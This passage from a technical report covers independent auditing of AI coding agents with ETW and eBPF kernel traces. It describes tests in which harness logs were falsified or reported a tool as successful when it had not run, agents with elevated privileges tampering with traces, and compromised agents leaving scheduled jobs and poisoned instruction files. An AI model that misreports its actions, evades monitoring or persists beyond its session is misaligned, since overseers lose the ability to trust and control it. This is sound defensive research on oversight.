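For the diverged verdict, Holmwood used a command that referred to the computer's name through an environment variable. The proxy log and the OpenTelemetry record both contained the variable. The ETW trace contained the actual name, because PowerShell had filled it in before starting the next program. The same substitution happens with folder paths, where it matters more. A harness record might show that an agent emptied a folder but identify the folder only by a variable, so the auditor would not know which folder it was.

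ETW recorded the text with the variable resolved here only because PowerShell passed that text to a second program. PowerShell's own process event still contained the unresolved variable. Many PowerShell commands, including the usual one for deleting files, run inside PowerShell without starting another program. In the example of the emptied folder, the auditor would probably have learned no more from process events than from the harness record, and would have needed file events.

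For the case of the tool that did nothing, Holmwood wrote an MCP server whose only tool took a command, ignored it and reported success. The proxy and OpenTelemetry records both showed a successful call. ETW showed no process containing the marker, and the file that the command would have created was not on the disk.

The disk check was important because a tool server can write a file or call a web service from within its own process, and ETW would record no new process in that case either. The verdict "not executed" therefore means only that no program started with the marker in its command line. Holmwood seems right to conclude more broadly that if OpenTelemetry cannot reveal that a tool did nothing, it also cannot reveal what a tool did, because the tool server supplies the name, the description and the result.

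The unreported executions are the most useful finding for anyone building a collector, because most of them occurred without a deliberate trick. In one run, ETW recorded 27 program starts under Claude Code that were missing from the other two records. Holmwood deliberately caused one of them, and the harness ran the other 26 on its own. These included many Git commands, a search of the running processes for other editors and agents, queries to the Windows registry (the system's database of settings) and encoded PowerShell commands. Holmwood traced them to Claude Code through process lineage and ruled out user-installed plugins by using a clean machine.

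Holmwood concedes that it may be wrong to treat these commands like tool calls. The model had not requested them, and a log of tool calls is not obviously incomplete without them. But an organisation that relies on such a log to know what the software did on a machine will miss them. They also complicate reconciliation, because an auditor who treated every unmatched process as suspicious would have had 26 false alarms in this one run. Exempting known commands would reduce the false alarms, but the list of exemptions would need review whenever the harness changed, and the auditor would no longer be checking the commands on it.

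Data volume is another practical problem. Each run produced around 900 process events, although it made only one tool call. Some of these were probably the lists of running processes that ETW adds at the start and end of a session, and others must have come from Windows programs unrelated to the agent. A collector can discard most of them by following process lineage down from the harness. Holmwood did not record file reads, which would have added many more events.

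Holmwood also ran altered copies of Claude Code. In one run, the proxy and OpenTelemetry records agreed, and only ETW showed that a different command had run. This matches the earlier result with the modified mini-SWE-agent.

These cases show that the records can disagree, but not how often they do. Holmwood designed the cases to produce disagreement, did not measure how reliably they worked, and says that many do not work every time because models respond unpredictably. The tests covered one harness, one operating system and one kind of kernel event. Origin is a security company, so it has an interest in the conclusion that organisations need monitoring on the machine itself.

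Holmwood assumed an attacker with full access to the machine and used that access to falsify the harness's records, but did not test whether the attacker could also falsify or stop the kernel trace. The results therefore support ETW as a check on a harness that lacks control over tracing, but not on someone with administrator rights.

Holmwood does not argue for replacing the harness record, because the kernel events contained no prompt.

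### Separate accounts for agents

In Holmwood's runs, as in most current use of coding agents, the account recorded in process events did not distinguish the agent from the developer. Microsoft has been working on this problem, and its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) sets the goal that people can observe all of an agent's actions and distinguish them from a user's. It also comes close to calling for an independent record: "Windows should be able to verify these actions with a tamper-evident audit log."

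Agents "must" be able to produce logs of their activities, but Windows only "should" be able to verify them. The document does not specify what the audit log would contain, who could read it or how anyone would detect a change, so it is best read as a design goal.

The same document describes the agent workspace, where an agent uses its own Windows account and sign-in session, separate from the user's. The agent can ask for access to six common folders, such as Documents and Downloads, and the user can allow or refuse this for each agent. When Microsoft last updated the document in December 2025, the feature was in preview and off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on.

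Giving the agent a separate account would help even without a new log, because ETW already records the account and session of every process. In the running example, the events for `pytest` and Git would carry the agent's account identifier, while commands the developer typed at the same time would carry the developer's. The account would not identify the tool call, however, because all commands from the same agent would carry the same identifier.

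Microsoft has also announced an Agent ID, separate from the user's ID, and says this makes it possible to audit every action an agent takes. Such an audit requires an identifier, but somebody still has to collect and keep the events that contain it.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

In June 2026 Microsoft released a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a system for restricting what an agent or its generated code can do. A developer lists the files and network destinations a task needs, and MXC runs the task in a container that is meant to block access to everything else. For the test run, the list might include the project folder and the Python installation, with no network access. In a later announcement, Microsoft gave the reason that "an agent cannot be its own security authority," which would apply equally well to logs.

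Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two main forms of isolation. Process isolation is lighter and suits coding agents. It keeps the code in the user's environment, so the account field in ETW's events would probably still contain the developer's account. Session isolation runs the work under a separate account in a separate sign-in session. Microsoft says Windows attributes all activity in such a container to the agent's identity, and that the combination enables "full auditability".

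Tyler Holmwood, who read the source code soon after its release, explains in *MXC Internals* (2026) that session isolation relies on a broker, a Windows component that does the privileged work for MXC. The broker creates a new account for the agent, gives it access to the listed folders, starts a session and runs the command under that account. MXC relays the output to the caller. At the end, the broker stops the session and removes the account.

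This broker runs the agent's processes and does not trace them, but its design affects how useful a trace is. If each run gets a new account that Windows later deletes, an auditor reading the trace a month later will find identifiers that no longer match any account, so someone has to record at the time which account each run used. Process lineage may also become less useful, because a Windows component may appear as the parent of the agent's process instead of the harness.

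Holmwood could not determine from the source how much privilege the agent's account has, because the broker sets it and the broker's code was not public. This matters because brokered tracing depends on the agent's account having no control over trace sessions.

MXC emits its own ETW events, which Microsoft's preview documentation lists under diagnostics, for troubleshooting. They could help an auditor work out why a container failed to start or which settings it received. But these events describe only MXC's own work. In the published design, the harness can prepare the settings and start MXC's program itself, so a harness that skipped MXC for one command would leave no MXC event for that command. An independent kernel trace would still record the process.

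Microsoft also warned in the preview's documentation that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently", because some of the generated rules were known to be too permissive. It said it would fix these rules before a wider release.

### What had shipped by December 2026

Microsoft declared MXC generally available in October 2026, in an announcement titled *Microsoft Execution Containers*. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) confirms this for Windows 11. However, the features most relevant to an audit were not yet available. The announcement says that Windows will "soon" use Entra, Microsoft's identity service, to help distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. It gives the same timing for extending Agent 365, Microsoft's management service for agents, so that IT staff can monitor agents running on a PC. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's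 AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reports that central management of MXC's process containers through Intune, Microsoft's device management tool, was also due "soon".

Microsoft has described its monitoring of agents on Windows as both available and forthcoming. In June it wrote that Agent 365 "now provides" integrated observability for agents on Windows, including those in MXC, but in October it described the monitoring of local agents as a future feature. As of November, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* stated that an organisation "can" tag an agent's processes for attribution, but that Entra "will help" distinguish agents from humans. A buyer who read only the June text might expect an audit trail that Microsoft still described in October as forthcoming.

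| Component | Status | Contribution to an independent record |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel process events in ETW | Long established | First-hand evidence of program starts, command lines and exit codes |
| Agent accounts and agent workspace | In preview at the last update, December 2025 | Separates the agent's processes from the user's |
| MXC | Generally available since October 2026 | Limits what the agent can do; its own ETW events are for troubleshooting |
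| Entra labelling of agent activity | Announced as coming "soon" in October 2026 | Would identify the agent across Microsoft's services |
| Monitoring of local agents through Agent 365 | Announced as coming "soon" in October 2026 | Could provide a central record, depending on where its data comes from |
| Tamper-evident audit log | Stated as a principle in 2025 | Would be the independent record itself |

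Microsoft does not appear to have shipped the tamper-evident log. None of the released components is an independent record by itself, because ETW keeps a protected history only if someone sets up a collector, and MXC is mainly meant to restrict agents. An organisation that wants such a record on Windows has to run its own privileged service, give the agent an account without administrator rights, and move the kernel's events to storage that neither the agent nor the harness can change.

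## Tracing tool calls on Linux with eBPF

With eBPF on Linux, the collector's author writes the program that the kernel runs, and so decides which events to record, which fields to keep and which processes to ignore. A collector on Windows is limited to the kernel events that Microsoft has defined. eBPF's flexibility is useful for auditing agents, but the author has more to get right.

eBPF is also a more practical way to collect exit codes than `strace`, which Dai and colleagues used to expose the misreported tests. `strace` relies on ptrace, an older Linux facility that passes control from the traced process to another process and back around each system call. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, rate ptrace as inefficient for this reason. An eBPF program runs inside the kernel while the kernel handles the event.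 If the collector attaches one to process exits, it can read the exit code from the kernel's own data on the process.

### From a program to a record

A collector can use a short eBPF program to record every program the agent starts, including `pytest`. The collector's developer writes the eBPF program, usually in C, and compiles it to bytecode, a set of instructions for a simple virtual processor. The collector then loads the bytecode into the kernel. By default, Linux allows only privileged users to do this, so an agent running under an ordinary account can't load its own eBPF programs or remove the collector's.

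A faulty program inside the kernel could crash the whole machine, so a kernel component called the verifier checks the bytecode before it runs. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two stages. The first examines the order in which instructions could run and rejects programs with loops or unreachable instructions. Newer kernels accept loops that are certain to end. The second stage simulates the possible paths through the program and tracks what each register, a small storage slot in the processor, could contain at each point. It skips a path only if an earlier one covered the same case.

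In the second stage, the verifier rejects a program that reads a register, or part of its temporary memory, before writing to it. It also rejects a program that uses a table entry without first checking that the entry exists. The verifier tracks the range of values a number can have, and uses these ranges to confirm that the program stays within the memory it may read. For example, if the program tests whether a value is greater than 8, the verifier treats the value as at least 9 on the path where the test succeeds.

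These checks make the program safe to run, but they don't show that it records events correctly. The verifier would accept a program that wrote the parent's process ID into the field for the child, or one that skipped every third event. Somebody still has to test the collector against activity whose details they already know.

The collector next attaches the eBPF program to a hook, which is a point in the kernel or in an application where eBPF programs can run. To record program starts, it could use `sched_process_exec`, which fires once the kernel has replaced the program in a process with a new one. When the shell's child process becomes pytest, the kernel runs the eBPF program, which reads the process ID, the user account and the new program's path.

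An eBPF program starts afresh each time it runs, so it stores anything it will need later in a map, a table in kernel memory. A collector for agents would probably use a map to list the agent's processes, starting with the harness, process 4100. The eBPF program would add any child that a listed process created and remove each process when it exits.

A collector without this step would record the harness and miss pytest. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes this as a practical pitfall, because its eBPF monitor attaches to one process ID. The researchers added hooks for all the system calls that create processes, and also followed Docker commands. Docker, which runs software in containers, needs separate treatment because a background service starts the container's processes, so they are not descendants of the harness.

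Linux also reuses process IDs, so the collector must remove a process's entry from the map when the process exits. If it missed pytest's exit, an unrelated program could later receive ID 4310 and appear in the trace as the agent's. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative for newer kernels, in which the monitor attaches its mark to the kernel's own data structure for the process, and the kernel discards the two together.

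The last step is to pass the record to the collector, a privileged program that runs outside the kernel. eBPF programs write their records to a ring buffer, a fixed-size block of memory that the collector empties. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer*, a program can reserve space in the buffer, write its record there and then either commit or discard it. The verifier rejects any program that reserves space and does neither.

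All the machine's processors can share one ring buffer, which delivers records in the order that eBPF programs reserved space for them. If pytest starts on one processor and exits on another a moment later, the collector still receives the start first. ETW, by contrast, has to sort events from separate buffers. When a ring buffer is full, the reservation fails immediately and the collector loses that record.

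### The 512-byte stack

An eBPF program has only 512 bytes of stack, the memory for its temporary values, but a Linux path can be up to 4,096 bytes long and a command line can be much longer. The program can avoid the stack by writing the record straight into the ring buffer, but then it has to reserve a fixed size, which the verifier checks before the program runs. It can also build the record in a map and copy it out when it is finished.

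The monitor in *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) needs scratch space because it examines messages to and from the model in pieces of up to about 128 KiB. Inside the kernel, it only searches for keywords that identify a prompt or a response, which usually occur near the start. A program outside the kernel reassembles the full text, and a flag on the record indicates when part of a message is missing.

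*Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026) shows a system-call trace that cuts paths off after 28 characters, so the library `libz.so` appears as `libz.s`. This hardly matters for finding a performance problem, but in an audit, two different files in the same deep folder would look like one. The collector should therefore store the whole path, or at least mark where it was cut.

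### What each kind of hook can prove

The choice of hook determines what an auditor can conclude from a record. One option is to attach eBPF programs to the fixed points where the kernel calls Linux Security Modules (LSMs). LSMs, such as SELinux, are kernel components that allow or refuse operations according to a policy.

| Hook | Where it runs | What its record can prove | Main weakness | Linux version |
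|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint | Points chosen by kernel developers, including the entry and exit of system calls | A process made this request, or received this result | Exists only where developers placed one | 4.7 |
| kprobe, kretprobe | Entry or return of nearly any kernel function | The kernel ran this function, or the function returned this value | The function may change between kernel versions | 4.1 |
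| fentry, fexit | Entry or exit of kernel functions, with less overhead | The same as a kprobe or kretprobe | The same as a kprobe or kretprobe | 5.5 |
| Security-module hook | Points where the kernel decides whether to allow an operation | Every other security module allowed the operation, if the program runs last | Does not show that the operation finished | 5.7 |
| uprobe, uretprobe | Entry or return of a function in an application or its library | The application called this function with this data, or received this data from it | Depends on how the application was built | 4.3 |

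Houssel and colleagues favour security-module hooks. The other kernel hooks need two attachments to capture both the details of an operation and the decision on it, which takes more CPU time. In a test that created 50,000 files, recording with a security-module hook added 7.3% to CPU time. Recording the same events at the same place added 10.0% with an fentry and fexit pair and 13.0% with a pair of kprobes. Security-module hooks also run after the kernel has made its own copy of the request's details, so they record those details more reliably than hooks at the entry to a system call.

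That is a good reason to use these hooks, but a record that an operation was permitted is weaker evidence than a record that it completed. The researchers wanted to leave out operations that a security module had refused, and one hook is enough for that. An auditor who needs to know whether a file changed also has to find out how the operation ended.

### Attempted and completed writes

For example, pytest opens a cache file to save its list of failed tests, and the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file. If that number is 3 and the list is 180 bytes long, pytest then makes the system call `write` with the number 3, the location of the text in memory and the length, 180.

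| What happens | Hook at entry | Security-module hook, running last | Hook at exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel accepts all 180 bytes | Write 180 bytes to file 3 | Allowed | 180 |
| Space runs out partway | Write 180 bytes to file 3 | Allowed | 100 |
| The disk is already full | Write 180 bytes to file 3 | Allowed | -28 |
| A security module refuses | Write 180 bytes to file 3 | No record | -13 |

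The entry record is the same in all four cases because the hook fires before the kernel processes the request. Only the exit hook captures the return value, which is the number of bytes accepted or a negative error code. A tracepoint at the exit does not receive the original request, so the program usually saves the request in a map at entry, retrieves it at exit, and writes one record containing the request and the return value.

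Cui and colleagues follow this rule in their monitor. They count a read or write only if it returned more than zero, and a rename only if it returned zero. For program starts and exits, they use dedicated kernel events such as `sched_process_exec`.

Failed attempts are common in ordinary work. In the trace from *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments*, a program looking for its libraries tries three times to open a file and gets -2, the code for a file that does not exist, before a fourth attempt succeeds and returns 3. An entry-only log would list four opened files when there was only one. An audit log should keep the failures and label them with their results, because an agent's failed attempt to read a password file is worth knowing about.

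An eBPF program can also copy some of the text being written, which ETW's classic file events leave out. This would let an auditor check a one-line change to `config.py` directly. But it would fill the log with source code, and sometimes with passwords, so logging a hash of the finished file instead is often better.

### Capturing the model's messages

The harness encrypts its connection to the model provider with TLS, the standard protocol for secure web traffic, so kernel hooks on the network calls capture only encrypted data. But the harness has to pass the readable text to a library before it is encrypted. In the widely used libraries OpenSSL and BoringSSL, `SSL_write` takes this text and `SSL_read` returns decrypted text.

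A uprobe can copy the request text when `SSL_write` is called, before encryption. It can copy the response text only when `SSL_read` returns, because the decrypted text isn't available until then. Both AgentLoupe and AgentSight, the monitor built by Zheng and colleagues, use these functions. Because providers stream long replies, the collector then has to join the pieces of each response, and often decompress them.

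In the running example, the captured text would include the request for `pytest` and its id, `toolu_example01`. The record would also contain the harness's process ID and a timestamp from the same machine as the kernel events. Nobody would have to change the harness or route its traffic through a proxy.

This part of the trace depends on how the application is built, because the collector has to attach the uprobe to the right function in the right file. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, examined three coding agents for the security company Sysdig, and each was built differently. Claude Code was a single file bundled with the Bun runtime, Gemini CLI was a script run by the machine's shared copy of Node.js, and Codex CLI was a standalone program written in Rust. A collector may find `SSL_write` in a shared library for one agent and inside the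 agent's own program file for another. Some Rust programs use an encryption library that has no function of that name.

Updates can break the capture too. Traceable, a company that monitors application traffic, had to update its eBPF tracer to support OpenSSL 3.3. Bao and colleagues say that adapting their monitor to another agent only requires attaching it to the correct function, but they acknowledge that they have not yet tested it on agents other than Claude Code and OpenClaw.

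Kernel hooks avoid this problem because all three agents must start programs through the same system calls. They also provide more reliable evidence if the harness is compromised, since the encryption functions that the uprobe monitors run inside the harness's own process. An auditor who distrusts the harness would do better to make a logging proxy the only route to the network, as Dai and colleagues did, and treat the uprobe's copy as a convenient extra.

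### A short trace and its fields

Suppose that the developer next asks the agent to refresh a data file, and the agent requests `make data`. Make, a build tool, looks up the instructions for `data` and starts `curl`, a program that downloads files. The harness and its shell run in a container. The collector might record the following, with times in seconds:

```
time    process parent started container event   path or address   result
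10.002  4402    4127   10.001  c7a1      exec    /usr/bin/make     0
10.015  4403    4402   10.014  c7a1      exec    /usr/bin/curl     0
10.048  4403    4402   10.014  c7a1      connect 203.0.113.10:443  -115
10.130  4403    4402   10.014  c7a1      open    /work/data.csv    5
10.131  4403    4402   10.014  c7a1      write   /work/data.csv    1820
10.140  4403    4402   10.014  c7a1      exit    /usr/bin/curl     0
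10.142  4402    4127   10.001  c7a1      exit    /usr/bin/make     0
```

The process and parent columns show the lineage from the shell (4127) through Make to curl. The start time is needed because Linux may assign ID 4403 to another process later the same day. Together, the process ID and start time identify one process on this machine until the machine restarts.

The meaning of the result column depends on the kind of event. For `open`, 5 is the new file descriptor, and for `write`, 1820 is the number of bytes written. The -115 beside `connect` means that the connection is still in progress, not that it failed. Curl does not wait for the connection to finish, so even an exit hook on `connect` cannot confirm that it succeeded. The collector would need a later event, such as the change in the connection's state when the other machine answers.

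The `write` system call identified the file only by the number 5. To fill in the path, the collector had to record which file curl had opened under that number, much as a Windows collector has to match file objects to names. The container column is also needed to identify the file, because each container can have its own view of the file system, and `/work/data.csv` may be a different file elsewhere on the machine.

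A real collector should also store the user account and the command's full arguments. Without the arguments, this trace would show which server curl contacted but not which page it requested. A real trace would also be much longer than this one, since curl opens its libraries and looks up the server's address before it connects.

Running the agent in its own container makes it easier to exclude other activity from the trace. The usual container software gives each container a cgroup, a kernel grouping of processes, and since Linux 6.0 a security-module program can attach to a single cgroup. The kernel then runs the program only for processes in that container. Houssel and colleagues ran the same workload in two containers and traced one of them. For a workload that started many processes, attaching the program to the cgroup added 0.45% to CPU time. Checking the container inside the eBPF program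 added 0.85%, and sorting the records afterwards added 1.66%.

### What existing collectors record

An organisation can use Falco, Tracee or Tetragon, established open-source security tools that monitor Linux machines with eBPF, rather than write all of this itself. *Welcome to Tetragon documentation*, from Cilium, the open-source project behind Tetragon, lists process execution, system calls, and network and file access among the events that Tetragon can detect. Tracee includes programs for many security events and can restrict its records to particular processes, users or containers. Tracee and Tetragon also record events from Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines.

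These tools already capture most of what an agent does on the machine. Using Falco and Sysdig's own tool, Hernández and Lo Prete traced a session in which an agent ran five commands in ten seconds, each in a new shell. The developer received a single response, while the kernel recorded 64 program starts and several outgoing web connections. These counts may not be typical, since they come from one session observed by a company that sells such monitoring.

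Identifying the agent was harder because, for a Node.js script such as Gemini CLI, the process table shows only the Node interpreter, which may be running many other programs. To make their rules work, Hernández and Lo Prete had to map each agent's installation paths and process ancestry separately. The rules detect when an agent is installed, when another program accesses its configuration, when it reads sensitive files, and when it is launched with its safety controls turned off.

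Such rules are meant to raise alarms, but an audit also needs ordinary events. If Falco reported only suspicious activity, an auditor could not confirm that `pytest` ran, because running tests is not suspicious. An organisation that adapts one of these tools should therefore configure it to record every process start, process exit and file change in the agent's container.

The tools also have no record of the conversation, so they cannot connect the process to `toolu_example01` or show what the developer asked for. Bao and colleagues point out that even research systems that track data passing between processes through files treat an agent's whole session as one unit. AgentSight and AgentLoupe narrow that gap by joining the captured messages to kernel events. Agent-Warden uses only kernel hooks, so it can mark activity as the agent's but cannot link it to a prompt.

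### How eBPF compares with ETW

| | ETW on Windows | eBPF on Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Extensibility | The collector chooses from existing kernel events with set fields | The author chooses the hook, the fields and the filter |
| Privileges | Administrators and LocalSystem services can control the kernel trace | By default, only privileged users can load programs |
| Blocking | None | Some programs can refuse an operation |
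| Work for the author | Process events already include the command line and exit status | The author has to extract these fields or use an existing tool |

ETW probably takes less work than eBPF for a basic record of commands and exit codes. eBPF is better when an auditor needs something the standard events leave out, such as the result of each write or the container's identity. However, an eBPF program attached to an internal kernel function may stop working after a kernel update, so it needs more maintenance.

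On both Linux and Windows, an agent with elevated privileges can tamper with the trace. A developer grants those privileges by letting the agent run commands as root on Linux or by approving the administrator prompt on Windows.

The clearest difference between ETW and eBPF is that an eBPF program on a security-module hook can block an operation before it happens, while ETW only carries events. *ActPlane* (2026) uses eBPF to enforce rules on agents and returns an explanation that the agent can act on. In a test of 361 safety tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it, and it increased running time by 1.9% to 8.4%. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) also puts enforcement in the kernel, on the grounds that a compromised agent will find it harder to tamper with there.

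An audit log does not need to block operations, and blocking them carries some risk because a mistaken rule could stop legitimate work. If an organisation blocks operations anyway, the log should record each refusal and the rule that caused it. Otherwise an auditor could mistake a blocked write for an ordinary error.

### eBPF for Windows

Microsoft's open-source project to bring eBPF to Windows could in principle give collectors the same flexibility they have on Linux. The project began with hooks for network traffic. Scorpio Software's *Introduction to eBPF for Windows* demonstrates one that runs when a program binds to a network address and can permit or deny the request. Collectors would also need process and file hooks for auditing. Microsoft's *progress on making ebpf work on windows* (2021) called observability hooks "probably our most requested future feature". Microsoft has since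 published a separate extension that gives eBPF programs access to existing public hooks in the Windows kernel.

Linux also lets a collector load new bytecode while the machine is running, whereas Microsoft's *Towards debuggability and secure deployments of eBPF programs on Windows* (2022) describes compiling each program in advance into a signed Windows driver. Because of the security risk, Microsoft limited interpreting bytecode inside the kernel to non-production builds. Scorpio Software's guide, written for version 0.20, has readers put a virtual machine into a test mode that accepts drivers without a trusted signature, which is fine for an experiment but unsuitable for a machine that produces audit evidence. Microsoft also began introducing a stricter policy on trusted kernel drivers with its April 2026 updates, initially in an evaluation mode, so an organisation that wrote its own eBPF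 programs for Windows would have to plan for signing them.

In April 2025, Cilium added Windows support to its eBPF library for the Go programming language. The first Windows version did not support the ring buffer, and Cilium warned that it was less stable than the Linux version. A later version added ring-buffer support for Windows, according to Cilium's *Releases*.

ITPro Today's *Exploring eBPF for Windows* concluded in November 2024 that eBPF for Windows was suitable for experiments but not for real-world use, and that Microsoft had announced no timeline. Microsoft does not appear to have declared it ready for production since. An organisation that has to audit agents on both systems would therefore do best to use eBPF on Linux and ETW on Windows, and convert both sets of events to the same fields.

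## Linking system events to the tool call that caused them

Neither ETW nor eBPF supplies the id of a tool call, so an auditor who finds that process 4310 ran pytest still has to work out that `toolu_example01` caused it. Attribution also has to allow for events that no tool call caused, because harnesses run commands of their own, as Claude Code did in Holmwood's tests.

A missed link between a system event and a tool call makes something the agent caused look like ordinary activity on the machine, while a false link attributes someone else's activity to the agent. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

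### Inferring the cause from clues

AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues published in August 2025, infers the links after the events happen. A program outside the kernel reads the captured messages and system events as they arrive, fills in details such as full file paths, and keeps a process tree. It then applies the three clues described earlier: process lineage, closeness in time and matching text. An event counts as close in time if it falls within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model's response. The paper gives no rule for weighing the clues when they disagree. A second language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, then reads the assembled trace and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

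The time window is short compared with real tool calls. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, timed the tool calls in 144 software tasks that Claude Code worked on. Calls that read or edited a file took under half a second, but Bash commands averaged 4 to 6 seconds. Pytest saves its list of failed tests at the end of its run, so the window would normally have closed by then, and only process lineage could link that write to the tool call. If a permission prompt appears and the developer takes 20 seconds to approve the command, even the start of pytest falls outside the window. A longer window would catch these events, but also events from the next call and any commands the harness ran by itself in between.

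Matching system events to tool calls by command text fails when an agent repeats a command, as coding agents often do. If an agent runs `pytest` several times, a process event for `pytest` matches every one of those calls. In 28 of the 33 tasks that used Claude Haiku 4.5, *AgentCgroup* found at least three Bash calls in a row that ran the same test command. With the other model, GLM-4.7-Flash, this happened in 108 of 111 tasks, and one series reached 56 retries.

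The text of a command can also change before it reaches the program, because several pieces of software interpret it first. For example, `console.log("test")` can arrive as `console.log(test)` if one of them reads the quotation marks as part of its own syntax and removes them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 shell calls from the ordinary work of six developers on Windows. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. It changed none of the simpler calls, so matching should still work for a command like `pytest`.

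Comparing commands character by character adds false mismatches. In a test by Yang and colleagues, it reported 15 of 35 pairs of equivalent commands as changed. They got better results by running both versions through the receiving program's parser, without executing anything, and comparing the parsed output. An auditor who matches commands should do the same.

AgentSight's overhead was small:

| Task given to Claude Code | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
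|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The paper summarises this as less than 3%, which is true of the average but not of the first two tasks. Each figure also comes from three runs with tracing and three without, which is very few for an agent that may take a different route each time. In *AgentCgroup*, three runs of Claude Code on the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds.

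Zheng and colleagues tested the joined trace in three case studies. In the first, the hidden-instruction attack described earlier, the model that read the trace flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal and gave the trace a high attack score. In the second, a research agent kept calling a web search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the model identified the loop and its cause. In the third, six coding agents worked on one repository, and the trace showed that some were waiting for each other and retrying because they needed the same locked files.

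These cases suggest that the trace can help somebody diagnose a run, but the researchers did not count how many events AgentSight linked to the right response, and the search loop was visible in the model traffic alone. Their statement that the clues "definitively establish causal relationships" goes further than this evidence. To measure accuracy, they would need events with known causes, which Holmwood's markers could supply. A researcher could run a few thousand marked commands, hide the markers from AgentSight, and count its correct, incorrect and missed links.

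Until somebody does this, an auditor should store the inferred links separately from the second model's explanation. That model's input includes text that the agent wrote or fetched, so its explanation is only an interpretation of the evidence.

An auditor also needs to know which mode AgentSight ran in. According to Zheng and colleagues' documentation for version 1.0.29, its live view falls back to process snapshots and the agents' own session files when it lacks the privileges for eBPF. Those session files are harness records, so comparing them with the harness record is not an independent check.

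### A scheduled job that runs after the agent has gone

Suppose the developer asks the agent to set up a daily test run at 15:00. The agent writes a script, `daily.sh`, and schedules it with cron, the Linux service that starts jobs at set times. The session ends at 14:00, and cron runs the script an hour later.

Lineage does not link the job to the agent because the job descends from cron, which has been running since the machine started. Timing does not link them either, because the job runs an hour later, far outside the half-second window. AgentSight would probably not store the events at all, since its kernel filter discards activity outside the agent's process tree.

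Bao and colleagues designed AgentLoupe for this situation. When it recognises a new prompt in the captured traffic, it labels the thread that sent the prompt with a number that identifies that interaction with the model. The label then spreads by fixed rules. A new process inherits its parent's label. A process that writes to a file leaves its label on the file, and a process that later opens or executes the file receives that label. Labels pass between processes over network sockets in a similar way.

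If the request for the daily test run has the label 57, the rules would work as follows:

| Time | Event | How the label moves |
|---|---|---|
| 13:55 | The agent's shell writes `daily.sh` | Shell to script |
| 13:55 | The agent's `crontab` command saves the schedule | Command to schedule |
| 13:56 | Cron opens the changed schedule | Schedule to cron |
| 14:00 | The agent and the harness exit | Both files and cron keep it |
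| 15:00 | Cron starts a shell for the job | Cron to shell |
| 15:00 | The shell opens `daily.sh` and starts pytest | Script to shell, then shell to pytest |
| 15:01 | Pytest saves its list of failed tests | Pytest to cache file |

An auditor who finds the cache file can look up interaction 57 and read the developer's request.

Bao and colleagues tested two cases of this kind. In one, a compromised agent left a scheduled job, and AgentLoupe traced the job's later network connection to the interaction that produced its script. In the other, an agent changed a project's instruction file, and an agent in a later session followed the new instruction. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. The researchers argue that AgentSight would miss both links, which seems right given its design, but they acknowledge that they have not yet compared the two tools on such cases in the same environment.

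They did compare running times, using the average of five runs:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe, labels not passed on | AgentLoupe, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 1.7% | -0.1% | 7.7% |

Tracing cannot have made the compiler faster, so differences of a percentage point or two in this table are probably noise. The compilation result is the most informative because compiling involves few model calls and many system calls. Passing labels between processes and files accounted for nearly all of the overhead in that test.

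AgentLoupe's label identifies an interaction with the model, so when one reply requests several tool calls, an auditor needs other clues to choose between them. The label can also be out of date. The sample harness in the first section keeps one shell running and sends it each command as text. Under AgentLoupe's rules, that shell would inherit a label when it started, and the paper describes no rule for updating it when a new command arrives through the shell's input. Pytest would then probably carry the label of the first interaction. Harnesses that start a new shell for each command avoid this outdated label.

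A label establishes that a chain of recorded operations connects an event to an interaction. Bao and colleagues call the association between label and event "definitive", but opening a file is weak evidence that its contents influenced what the process did next. They say they have not measured how often the labels produce false links or miss real ones.

### Four rules for processes and files

Agent-Warden, by Cui and colleagues, relies only on kernel events. It therefore works even where a monitor could not read the harness's messages, but it cannot identify the tool call behind an event. It marks processes and files as having some connection with the agent, and the mark records nothing more.

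Four rules govern the mark:

1. A new process inherits its parent's mark, and a process keeps its mark when it loads a different program.
2. A marked process that successfully writes to a regular file marks the file, which keeps the mark if somebody renames it.
3. A process that successfully reads from a marked file becomes marked.
4. When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

In each case a mark passes from a source to a target. For a write, the source is the process and the target is the file, and for a read it is the other way round. Cui and colleagues express the rules as an equation in Boolean algebra, where 1 stands for marked and 0 for unmarked:

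```
m(t+1) = m(t) OR (m(t) × C(t))
```

Here `m(t)` is a row with one entry for every process and file, and `C(t)` is a table that contains a single 1, in the source's row and the target's column. Multiplying `m(t)` by `C(t)` copies the source's mark into the target's position, and the OR combines it with any mark the target already had. OR never turns a 1 into a 0, so a mark lasts as long as the kernel keeps the data that holds it.

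In the earlier request for `make data`, curl saved `data.csv`. The developer might also have a script, `report.sh`, that started before the agent did and uses `sort` to read that file.

| Event | Newly marked |
|---|---|
| Agent-Warden begins with the harness | Harness |
| The harness starts a shell, which starts Make, which starts curl | Shell, Make, curl |
| Curl writes `data.csv` | `data.csv` |
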